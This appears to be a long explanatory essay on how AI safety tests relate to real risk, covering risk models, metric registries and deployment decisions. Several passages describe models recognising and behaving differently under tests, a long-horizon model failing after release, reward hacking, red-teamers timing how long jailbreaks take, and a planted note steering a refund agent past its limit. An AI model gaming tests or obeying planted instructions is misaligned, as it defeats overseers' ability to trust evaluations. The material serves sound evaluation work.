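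The trial did not find the clear advantage for novices that one might have expected from the models' strong scores on biology benchmarks. The benchmarks may have measured the models' knowledge correctly, but the trial did not support inferring a novice's success in the lab from that knowledge. Lab work also requires manual skill, patience and the ability to notice that something has gone wrong.

The trial was too small to show that the models gave no help. The percentages correspond to about four of the 77 people with the models and five of the 76 without them, so one more success with the models would have made the rates almost equal. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with the models to about 7 points better, which would mean that the models doubled the completion rate. The researchers would have needed roughly 320 people in each group,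 about four times as many as they had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

The result is a reason to doubt a link between benchmark scores and laboratory success unless other evidence supports it. It does not show that current models are safe, because the models tested date from mid-2025.

A system can also pass its tests and then misbehave in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long-running tasks and released to a limited number of the company's own staff. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. It attributed part of the problem to persistence, since a model that works for longer has more opportunities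 to take an unwanted action.

OpenAI selected and described this single case, but it is direct evidence about criterion validity because it compares test results with later behaviour. The old tests may have been sound for short tasks, but they had become poor evidence about a system that staff now used differently. At that point, the links from those tests to a claim about safe internal use would have needed review.

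### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, its behavior in tests is harder to compare with its behavior in use. Clues in a test environment can include implausible names, a mailbox with no history, or a temptation that appears too conveniently. A model can respond to these clues without a hidden plan, since training may have rewarded it for caution in situations that look like tests.

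The possible size of the error follows from a simple model. Suppose that an AI system misbehaves at a rate m when it takes a situation to be real and never when it detects a test. If it recognises a share r of test situations, then

measured rate = (1 − r) × m.

With m at 5% and r at 80%, the measured rate would be 1%. If the system never mistook real situations for tests, its rate in use would be 5%. If it recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero however it behaved in use, and running more tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

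An evaluator can't safely reverse the formula to recover m. Estimates of r usually come from what the model writes in its reasoning or answers when asked, and it may recognise a test without mentioning it. It may also notice a test without acting on it. A more direct approach is to run the same task with and without the suspected clues and compare the behaviour, though this only tests clues that somebody thought to remove.

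The direction of the error isn't certain either. According to the RBC-Ukraine news report *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI found that models with higher "metagaming" scores followed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. Metagaming is, roughly, reasoning about how somebody will test or score the model. Tests would therefore have made those models look worse at following warnings than they were in use. The finding concerns only warnings, so it may not extend to deception or sabotage.

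The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic tells its evaluators to match the test's environment and method of access to the risk being tested, and to use scenarios that credibly represent real use. For the invented firm, this means putting the doctored invoices into a copy of its mailbox, with ordinary supplier names and amounts and a dummy bank account that looks like the real one. The dummy account can reveal the test if it accepts payments that the bank would reject, so the testers should also copy the bank's error messages.

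Live internet access makes a test more realistic and therefore more convincing, but it may also let an agent do real damage. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access. It added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still needed a connection. The safer tests may be less like real use, so the company has to weigh the harm a test could cause against the quality of the evidence.

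### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about their own tests

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, says that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Such a claim needs a trace link to a threat before it can support a decision, because the new model might have improved only on threats that the buyer doesn't face.

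Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how inclined a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be. By this definition, a test of whether a model can write malicious code is a capability test rather than a safety evaluation. Both can help assess the same threat, but they measure different things. A model that could help a criminal but reliably declines has a dangerous capability and, under the test conditions, a safe inclination.

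Much of Anthropic's advice concerns refusal rates. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counted only refusals, but it would fail someone in a crisis who needed support or directions to human help. Measuring both rates checks discriminant validity, because a model that refuses too much and one that refuses only harmful requests can get the same refusal score on a list that contains only harmful requests.

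Anthropic also wants evaluators to test whole conversations. In its example, reported by Business Standard, a user asks for dating advice on behalf of a recently widowed relative and gradually reveals a romance scam. Each question could seem acceptable on its own. Anthropic has another AI model play the user and respond to each answer, and the tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

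Testing a model in conversations with a simulated user is closer to real misuse than asking it a list of single questions, but the score then depends on the length of the conversation. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a five-reply conversation would fail 9.6% of the time. A model tested on long conversations could look worse than one tested on short ones only because of the length, so evaluators have to report it. They also have to check the simulated user, because Caban reports 9-point differences between simulators.

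Anthropic recommends checking AI judges' scores against those of human experts. A judge may rate a reply as safe because it contains a warning, even if harmful instructions follow. Alongside this recommendation, Business Standard reports on a benchmark that Anthropic introduced in August 2026, in which a model judged proposals for AI safety research and agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. This result is a reason to measure AI judges' accuracy on each task separately. It is not an estimate of how well they score safety tests, because judging research proposals is a different task from spotting harmful replies.

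OpenAI's statement followed on 3 December. *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the company's methods for measuring alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) into fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors search for bad behaviour. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary, the company thinks fixed tests let it compare generations of models, notice when something has become worse, and see whether a repair worked. However, these tests cover known problems in selected environments, and models may learn to recognise their patterns.

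Anthropic, by contrast, stresses new and varied test material, because a model that met the questions in training may score well by recognising them. But a developer that replaces its whole test each time can't tell whether a change in score comes from the model or the test. Keeping some questions fixed for comparison and using new ones for claims about current performance would address both problems, provided that the developer scores the two parts separately.

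Adversarial auditing can find failures that fixed tests and ordinary use don't reveal. OpenAI, which uses AI agents for this work, accepts that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and that they don't indicate how often a problem occurs in practice. An evaluator therefore can't treat an auditor's discoveries as a rate. If an auditor found one way to make the invented assistant pay a fraudster, the firm would have a flaw to fix, but it couldn't compare that discovery with its threshold of 12.5% of campaigns.

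OpenAI argues that the three methods together give stronger evidence than any one alone. This is reasonable where their weaknesses differ. For instance, monitoring real use can catch a failure that a model hid during the fixed tests, as long as the monitor can recognise it. The combination adds less if the model being tested, the auditor and the judge are all the same kind of model, because all three could share a blind spot. Caban makes this point about tests where one provider supplies several components.

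Neither company's statement is an independent check on its tests, but OpenAI has agreed to one for part of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a plan for staff from Transluce, an outside research organisation, to work at OpenAI for six weeks. They will review the scope and quality of its internal alignment tests and examine how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a good score without doing the intended task. Six weeks may be enough to compare the tests with the properties they are supposed to measure, but checking their scores against models' later behaviour in use would probably take longer.

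## Turning a test result into a risk estimate and a decision

Even a valid score leaves out most of what a decision maker needs to know. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk as expected harm per year, which is the product of four factors: the number of people who would attempt a given kind of attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage from a successful attempt.

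A safety test usually provides evidence about only the probability of success, and often about only one step toward it. The invoice test, for example, doesn't cover the bank's step.

AI can change the other factors too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes efficacy uplift, which makes an attack more likely to succeed, from volume uplift, which lets attackers launch more attacks, and target uplift, which lets them target larger or better-defended victims. Suppose a model raises an attack's success rate from 2% to 3%, triples the number of attacks and doubles the average loss. Expected harm rises ninefold, but a test that measures only the success rate would show a 50% increase.

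### The invoice assistant's yearly loss

The invented firm's threat model already contains the other factors: 50 campaigns a year, a bank that lets through 20% of fraudulent payments, and a loss of $20,000 each time. With the 18.2% chance per campaign that follows from two successes in 200 attempts,

expected annual loss = 50 × 0.182 × 0.2 × $20,000 ≈ $36,400.

The finance director will accept a loss of up to $25,000. Given the test's margin of error, the loss could be anywhere from about $5,000 to $103,000, so the result doesn't prove that the assistant is too risky. But the director needs evidence that the loss will stay within the limit before letting the assistant pay without confirmation, and the test doesn't provide it. A person should therefore keep confirming payments.

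A longer test could change that. The tolerated loss corresponds to a success rate of about 0.67% per attempt. If that were the true rate, 449 independent attempts would all fail slightly less than 5% of the time, so a run of 449 attempts without a success would support the claim at 95% one-sided confidence. (The earlier figure of about 550 was for a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.) If the firm wants to allow for one success, it needs about 710 attempts. It has to choose the number of attempts beforehand, because testers who can extend a failed test until it passes will approve a bad assistant too often. The attempts also have to differ in substance, because 449 variations on one trick would provide much less evidence.

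The director should also decide whether $25,000 is an average or a limit. Losses come in steps of $20,000. At the estimated rate, and with independent campaigns, the firm has a 16% chance of losing nothing in a given year and a 55% chance of losing $40,000 or more. A first year without losses would therefore be weak evidence of whether the estimate was right. Even an assistant that exactly met the threshold would cost the firm at least $40,000 in 36% of years.

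Writing out the factors reveals other options. If the firm let the assistant pay invoices unattended only up to $4,800, even the upper end of the range would be about $24,800 a year. The firm would have to check that fraudsters didn't respond by sending more invoices, and that the bank was as good at stopping small payments as large ones.

### From refusal rates to exposure

For a public chatbot, the number of attempts depends on what users ask. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting a model's failures by how common each kind of request is:

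calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The paper applies this formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of the printed results don't follow from the formula.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
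| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The paper's appendix has the last two refusal rates the other way round. With those rates, the formula gives 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content, so the main table probably has both the rates and the results in the wrong rows. With either set of rates, the model answers requests for sexual content six to ten times as often as requests about violence, which is the reverse of what the printed results suggest.

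The method still works despite the error. The exposures differ by a factor of several hundred, although the refusal rates look fairly similar, at 80% to 98%. Exposure doesn't measure severity, however, and self-harm, the rarest category in the table, may well include the most serious cases. The benchmark also scores some replies as ambiguous, and the formula counts these as failures. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users may not be typical.

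Yu and colleagues convert exposure to loss by estimating a platform's yearly copyright liability. They assume 1,000 daily users who send ten requests each, or about 3.65 million requests a year. About 1% of requests are attempts to get past safeguards, 0.6% of those succeed, 0.2% of successes lead to a lawsuit or payment, and the typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. The 1% covers all attempts to get past safeguards because the paper has no figure for those about copyright.

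The award figure is a larger problem. It is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the rare awards in the millions, but an expected loss requires the ordinary average. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve with the spread the paper reports, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher and the expected liability is about $180,000. Yu and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration, but anyone who reuses it should substitute the ordinary average.

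In a 2026 illustration, Yu and colleagues consider teenagers in the United States who ask chatbots about mental health. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate answers at the same rate, 12.5%, in conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury. But the researchers estimate that the potential-harm burden is about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model. This burden combines the number of conversations, the severity of the scenario, and how far the answers fall short of good practice.

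Usage explains the difference. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT reached 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%, which alone would make ChatGPT's burden about 20 times as large. The ratio is only 14 because ChatGPT's burden per conversation was about 30% lower. A health authority deciding where an improvement would help the most teenagers should look at the total burden. For a parent choosing between the two chatbots, the relevant measure is the burden per conversation, which is lower for ChatGPT.

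Some of the inputs are doubtful. The printed share for Google's Gemini is 10%, but its monthly count implies about 23% if the column counts inadequate conversations, or 18% if it counts all conversations. The shares also measure general use rather than use for mental-health advice. The paper's figure of 5.4 million teenagers seeking such advice comes from a study that, judging by its title, also covers young adults. An error in that figure would change any absolute count but not the 14-fold comparison, where it cancels out. A language model graded the answers, and it agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of a sample of only 30. Yu and colleagues say that the burden is a guide to priorities and doesn't estimate how many people come to harm.

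### The uplift model

The same approach is harder to apply to deliberate misuse, where safeguards work partly by making attackers give up. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, asks what to measure about a safeguard and what threshold to set for a given level of risk. It worked on an answer with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The paper's uplift model estimates how much of that danger remains with the safeguards on.

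The model measures the strength of safeguards by how long it takes to get around them. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each red-teamer gets fulfilled against the hours spent evading the safeguards. A separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after an account ban, and the developer adds that time to the total. Red-teamers may start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker would need answers in a particular order, so this part of the test errs on the side of caution.

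The inputs come from three kinds of work:

- Threat modelling supplies the number of attempts per year (a), the expected damage per success (D), the distribution of how long novices persist (f), and their chance of success after time t without the assistant, p_none(t).
- Experts use capability tests to estimate the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, p_pre(t), and the number of requests a novice makes per unit of time (Q).
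- Red teaming supplies E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

The safeguards shift the curve of success against time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

A novice who would need r/Q weeks with an unprotected assistant reaches the same chance of success only after a further E(r) weeks. The risk in each situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

and the uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. (The paper's formula for the case with no assistant contains p_pre, but its own definitions call for p_none.)

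As an invented example, suppose ten novices a year make an attempt. Half give up after four weeks and half after twelve, and a success causes $100 million of damage on average. Evading the safeguards adds eight weeks to requests that would otherwise take four.

| Situation | Chance of success in four weeks | Chance of success in twelve weeks | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.05 |
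| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 0.60 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 2% | 0.10 |

With safeguards, a novice who persists for twelve weeks gets only as far as one who spent four weeks with the unprotected assistant. The uplift is 0.05 successes, or $5 million a year, compared with $55 million without safeguards. The developer can compare the $5 million with a threshold set in advance.

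Safeguards can weaken after release, for example if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the assistant answer any request. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to pass the threshold after such a publication, because novices still needed time to carry out their attempts. A developer who could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act before the risk passed the threshold. The one-month figure is an arbitrary placeholder, and a month would be far too slow for a harm that someone could cause in days. The paper leaves such harms as an open problem.

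Clymer and colleagues call their work a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They list six assumptions behind the uplift model and say that some are false, though developers can make all of them conservative. Two of the assumptions are that the number of attempts is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, so the model leaves out the volume and target uplift described above. If the assistant in the invented example attracted 20 novices instead of ten, its uplift would be 0.15 successes a year, three times as high, with the same red-teaming results.

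### Thresholds from linked probabilities

The uplift model has a fixed set of inputs, but evidence about cyber-attacks comes from many sources and keeps changing. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set and monitor risk thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows showing which influence which. Each node has a probability for each of its possible states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. When new evidence shows which state one node is in, analysts can recalculate the probabilities for the others. The starting probabilities can come from tests, incident records and expert judgement.

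Jackson and colleagues' main example is phishing, where an attacker sends a deceptive message to obtain passwords or money. Their diagram links variables such as a model's command of language and the quality of email filters to whether an employee opens a malicious email. The diagram is only an illustration, and a smaller network is enough to show the arithmetic. The click rates in the smaller network come from an experiment they cite. In that experiment, automated, personalised messages got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Human experts did about as well as the automated messages. The network's other numbers are invented.

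| Node | Probability |
|---|---|
| The model writes phishing messages at expert level | 30% |
| The model passes a writing test | 90% if it writes at expert level, 20% if not |
| The email filter stops a message | 50% if the message is expert-level, 80% if not |
| An employee clicks on a message that arrives | 54% if the message is expert-level, 12% if not |

An expert-level message has a 0.5 × 0.54 = 27% chance of getting through the filter and drawing a click. For any other message, the chance is 0.2 × 0.12 = 2.4%. Before the test, the overall chance is 0.3 × 27% + 0.7 × 2.4%, or about 9.8%. Suppose the threshold for action is 15%.

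The model then passes the test. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it writes at expert level becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%,

and the chance of a click per message rises to about 18.6%, which is above the threshold. If the model had failed, the chance would have fallen to about 3.7%. Now suppose that companies install a better filter, which stops 80% of expert-level messages too. The chance drops to about 7.9%, and the risk is back below the threshold although the model is as capable as before.

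The calculation also works backwards. If an investigator knew only that one of the model's messages had drawn a click, the probability that the model writes at expert level would rise from 30% to 83%. Jackson and colleagues recommend using this kind of reasoning to trace which conditions could push a risk over its threshold, and varying one input at a time to see which matters most.

A realistic network would need many more nodes, and someone would have to revise both its structure and its numbers when attackers changed their methods. Jackson and colleagues report that no standard method exists for turning a test score into a probability, a step the example skips by assuming the 90% and 20% figures. They also warn that companies may exaggerate threats in industry reports, a major source of data, to increase demand for security products. No one can check a network's predictions against a record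 of intolerable events, because no such dataset exists.

### The objection about false precision

All of these estimates contain guesses, and multiplying guesses can produce an exact-looking number that nobody has good reason to believe. Shostack made this complaint about Microsoft's DREAD scores. In the phishing network, an expert who puts the initial probability of expert-level writing at 10% instead of 30% would get a 10.6% chance of a click from the same passed test. That is below the threshold, so this expert would make the opposite decision from one who started at 30%.

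A deeper version of the objection, which Yu and colleagues cite from Roel Dobbe's paper on system safety, is that probabilistic risk assessment may not suit AI systems because their failures emerge from complex interactions. Khlaaf makes the same point against methods borrowed from hardware. An estimate made by multiplying a list of factors leaves out any failure that nobody thought to include. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same problem. Engineers in those fields treat the estimates as approximate, use them to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk, and then add safety margins and qualitative analysis.

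Defenders also argue that people who refuse to estimate risk still guess at it. A firm that allows unattended payments because "only 1% of attacks succeed" has judged that fraudsters are few or that losses are small, but nobody can check that judgement because it isn't written down. Once the experts in the phishing example see that they disagree about the 10% and the 30%, they can design a better writing test. Murray and colleagues add that numbers can turn out to be wrong in a way that words such as "significantly" cannot. If a risk model predicts ten times the usual damage and yearly losses don't rise, somebody has to review the model.

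That reply is convincing for the invoice firm, which can count campaigns and ask the bank how many fraudulent payments it stops. It is weaker for rare catastrophes, where the estimates may never be tested and experts may share the same mistaken assumptions. Even there, a range is better than a single figure. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for every factor, then run Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw a random value for each factor and combine them. If four independent factors are each uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, their product is typically uncertain by a factor of about four. The worst case is a factor of 16, which requires every estimate to be wrong in the same direction, as could easily happen if the experts share a bias.

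Very cautious inputs don't solve the problem either. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative estimates risk "crying wolf" and burdening developers without need.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI developers mostly act on capability thresholds, but Murray and colleagues object that a capability is only a source of risk. Jackson and colleagues found further weaknesses in the cyber thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. Most were yes-or-no cut-offs that used undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant", and many left the assumed skill of the model's user unclear. One of the more precise thresholds, from the developer Magic, included a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's costs for certain attacks.

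Capability thresholds still have practical advantages. A developer can test a capability before release without knowing how many attackers exist, and Gekker and colleagues argue that experts can agree more easily on the result. A risk threshold depends on facts outside the developer's control, as in the example of the better email filter. It also gives a developer who wants to release a model more assumptions to adjust. For example, halving the assumed number of attackers halves the estimated risk, and no test of the model would reveal the change.

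A risk threshold has the advantage of being defined by what people want to prevent, and it allows comparison with other dangers. Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where the US regulator requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. A capability threshold has no equivalent figure. But aviation has long records of failures, while Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on harm from AI are scarce.

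Either kind of threshold also needs a fixed baseline. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing each new model with existing ones can gradually normalise an intolerable risk. If five releases each increase risk by 20% over the previous one, risk rises to about two and a half times its original level, even though no single increase looks alarming.

The two kinds of threshold work best together. The invented firm started with a risk threshold, a tolerated loss of $25,000, and derived from it a limit of 12.5% of campaigns, which testers can check directly. A developer can do the same with a dangerous capability by estimating the level at which the risk would become unacceptable and setting the capability threshold there before the test. The developer can then recalculate the threshold when the number of attackers or the quality of defences changes. If the estimate is very uncertain, the developer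 should set the threshold lower.

The finance director can decide how much loss to tolerate because the firm would bear it. The people who would receive the phishing messages cannot make that choice, so Jackson and colleagues treat when a risk becomes intolerable as a social question rather than a statistical one.

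## Keeping the record and removing metrics without a basis

The invented firm's limit of 12.5% of campaigns depends on how many campaigns it expects, how much fraud the bank stops, and how much loss the director tolerates. Any of these may change after the test, and the people who know where the limit came from may leave. Flanagan, Das and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs*, classify the ways metrics fail when banks use generative AI. Two of these are that nobody keeps a metric's definition, history and owner in one place, and that experts leave and the team loses the reasons for the metric. Specialists at the bank BNY rated both as high in probability and impact, though these are opinions from one company. Flanagan and colleagues recommend a central registry of metrics, a log of changes and a metric steward.

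### One row per metric

A registry can be a table with one row for each metric. The two rows below are for the invented example, with a new detail added. The assistant writes to suppliers in fixed templates but can attach documents from its mailbox, and the person who confirms payments also checks those attachments.

| Metric | Decision | Threat | Claim | Test conditions | Threshold | Validity evidence | Owner | Review by |
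|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that lead to a fraudulent payment order | Unattended payment | Outsider sends doctored invoices | Fraud by outsiders costs at most $25,000 a year | Outside mail only; 20 attempts; all three tricks | 12.5% of campaigns | Two people agree on the payment log; no comparison with real fraud yet | Head of IT security | 1 January 2027 |
| Campaigns that leak confidential mail | Unattended payment | Outsider hides an instruction to attach other people's mail | Outsiders rarely obtain confidential mail | Outside mail only; 20 attempts | Not set | None yet | Head of IT security | 1 January 2027 |

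The leak metric has no threshold, so "rarely" in its claim has no definite meaning. The director needs to choose a threshold before the test. The fraud metric is due for review on 1 January because its threshold depends on the bank's 80% figure, which the treasurer has to check by then.

The table leaves out the results. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, and recommends separate records for the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision. Otherwise, people may treat a passing test as permission to deploy.

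The owner should be someone who will still have the job on the review date. Responsibility can become unclear even at a large developer. According to the *Financial Times*, in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Reading the record in both directions

To find unlinked metrics, an auditor takes each number in the safety report and looks for its threat, claim and decision. Finding all three isn't enough if someone wrote the threat to fit a convenient benchmark. To find uncovered threats, the auditor goes through the threat model, including its exclusions, and looks for evidence that addresses each entry.

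The firm can do one of three things with an unlinked metric. It can link the metric to a threat if someone can show how what it counts leads to a loss, and then set a threshold before the next test. It can keep the metric as exploratory, so testers continue to run it but the safety claim doesn't rely on it. Or it can remove the metric from the claim, though the test may still be worth running for another product with a different threat model.

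TRACE, a threat-modelling method published in June 2026, has a similar rule for claims in a threat model. If nobody can trace a claim to its basis, the analyst should remove it, rewrite it as an assumption or record it as an open question. Beyer developed the rule partly for language models that draft threat models, since they can make unsupported assumptions about a system sound plausible.

The rule doesn't cover metrics, but most of it can be applied to them. Retiring a metric is like removing a claim, and an open question is a good reason to run an exploratory test. Although a metric can't become an assumption, the firm can record the belief behind it as one. For example, if the firm thinks that an assistant with a high mathematics score will also read invoices accurately, it should record that belief and make someone responsible for checking it.

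### An audit of six metrics

Suppose the safety report on the invented assistant contains six metrics.

| Metric | Connection with unattended payment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that lead to a fraudulent payment order | Measures the main threat | Keep |
| Campaigns that leak confidential mail | Ending confirmation also ends the check on attachments | Keep, and set a threshold |
| Toxic language in replies | None, because messages to suppliers use fixed templates | Retire from this claim |
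| Refusal of questions about weapons | None, because permission to pay doesn't affect the answers | Retire from this claim |
| Score on a mathematics benchmark | No direct connection, but it may help explain other results | Use as context only |
| Genuine invoices with misread amounts | Misreading can cause overpayment, which the threat model omits | Add the hazard, then link the metric |

The leak metric shows why an auditor has to know how people use the system. The assistant can already read confidential mail, and the person who confirms payments is also the only one who checks the attachments. Removing that person would therefore increase the risk of a leak.

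The developer of the underlying model still needs the weapons figure, because its own threat model includes people who would misuse the model.

The mathematics score has no threshold and can't show that the assistant resists fraud. However, a sudden drop in the score might mean that the supplier has changed the model, which would be a reason to repeat the fraud test.

The sixth metric reveals an omission in the threat model, which covers only deliberate attacks. Suppose the assistant misreads the amount on four of 2,000 genuine invoices, or 0.2%. If the firm pays 6,000 invoices a year and each error costs $1,500 on average, the expected loss is 6,000 × 0.002 × $1,500 = $18,000 a year before any refunds. The $25,000 tolerance covers only fraud by outsiders, so the director needs to set a separate limit for mistakes. An auditor who deleted the metric because it had no recorded threat would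 have missed this hazard.

Starting from the threat model also reveals a problem with the firm's exclusion of dishonest employees. The exclusion was reasonable while a second person confirmed every payment, but the decision under review would remove that person. An employee could then submit an invoice from a company he owned, and nobody would look at it before the assistant paid. The firm should therefore move employee misuse from the exclusions to the list of threats and mark it as uncovered, because none of the six metrics addresses it.

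The firm may do better to require a purchase order approved by a second employee, and have the payment software reject any invoice without one, than to add another metric. Evidence that the software enforces this rule would then cover the threat.

### From evidence to authorisation and monitoring

R-BED also records the decision on each claim as one of four statuses: supported within stated limits, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. A claim about a rate counts as supported only if the developer set the threshold before the test and the upper end of the confidence interval is no higher than the threshold. The invented firm's fraud claim is unresolved because its interval runs up to about 52% of campaigns, above the 12.5% threshold.

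Eight rules determine whether someone may authorise the system. Among other things, an authorisation needs a named authoriser and an expiry date, and a safeguard counts only if there is evidence that it works. Nobody may approve full deployment while a claim about a high-consequence harm is unresolved.

Srivastava applies the rules to an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In three of 20 tests, a planted note made the agent attempt a refund above its limit. None of 25 forced over-limit attempts went through, but the upper bound on the success rate was 13.7%. This was above the 10% threshold, so the claim that a separate check blocks such refunds remained unresolved. After engineers added an independent check on the server, 60 further attempts also failed. The upper bound fell to 6.0%, which supported the claim for that version and those conditions.

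The rules still didn't allow full deployment, because no evidence from realistic use showed that the agent never completes an unauthorised refund. They did allow a 30-day trial on 5% of customer requests, with the server check in place. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has validated R-BED empirically, and that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

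R-BED assumes that someone has already chosen what to measure. Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Litmus*, describe a tool from the accounting firm PwC that helps make that choice. They cite a survey of 110 papers on language generation in which 76.9% of metric uses came without a rationale. Litmus analyses an AI system's source code, maps its components and prompts the people who run it to clarify anything the code leaves unclear. One question is whether it counts as a success or a failure when the system reports that it has too little evidence to answer, which determines whether a rise in such reports should set off an alarm.

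Litmus links each metric to the code and answers that support it. Where possible, it also pairs the metric with one that has the same rationale but monitors the system in use. For the invoice assistant, the share of test campaigns that succeed could be paired with the number of fraudulent payment orders found each month. When the code changes, Litmus regenerates only the metrics whose support has changed.

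In a trial on a system that answers scientific questions, a check within Litmus rejected 11 of 77 draft metrics because they didn't fit the component they were supposed to measure. Some tested document search in a component that only reads PDF files. The remaining metrics still covered all six kinds of failure on a list that Gupta and colleagues wrote themselves. The researchers haven't shown that Litmus chooses better metrics than a person would.

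Litmus also starts from the code rather than from a threat model, and the code might not reveal that a fraudster could hijack a supplier's mailbox. A firm could use TRACE to check its threats, Litmus to suggest metrics and R-BED to decide what the evidence permits, but it would still have to judge whether a metric addresses a threat.

### When to reopen the record

Some changes should prompt a review before the scheduled date. R-BED records which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on and how critical each part is. If the evidence depends critically on the model, a person reviews it after a small patch, testers repeat the test after a minor update, and the evidence becomes invalid after a major change. If the model matters only peripherally, only a major change requires a review. Srivastava offers these as adjustable defaults. They don't cover small patches that add up to a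 large change, so a firm should limit how many it accepts before retesting.

New tools and permissions also change what an adversary can do. If the invoice assistant were allowed to edit the file of bank details, one successful email could redirect every later payment meant for a supplier. The assumption that a campaign ends with its first payment would no longer hold, and neither would the 12.5% threshold.

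A test can also become less informative while the system stays the same. If the doctored invoices leak into the next model's training data, the firm should replace them. Saturation, such as a result of zero year after year, is good news if the test attacks still resemble those of real fraudsters, but it provides little reassurance if fraudsters have changed their methods. The head of IT security should therefore compare the test with recent attacks whenever the result stops changing.

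The firm should also reopen the record after any incident, including an attack that the bank stopped. It needs to know whether the attack was on the list of threats, whether a metric covered it, and whether the test conditions allowed for it.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

A developer can also drop a threat from its record, which leaves any metrics for that threat without a basis. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company prepares for AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm. An early version tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company announced that it would handle persuasion outside the framework.

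OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for tracking a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable and severe, where "severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the harm in the same way without advanced AI, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks didn't fit the criteria, and that many of them needed society-wide solutions.

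OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also said it was continuing to study how persuasive its models are.

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics had singled out the removal of persuasion. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe said that OpenAI seemed to be changing its approach and might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, but he criticised the end of required safety tests for fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular purpose.

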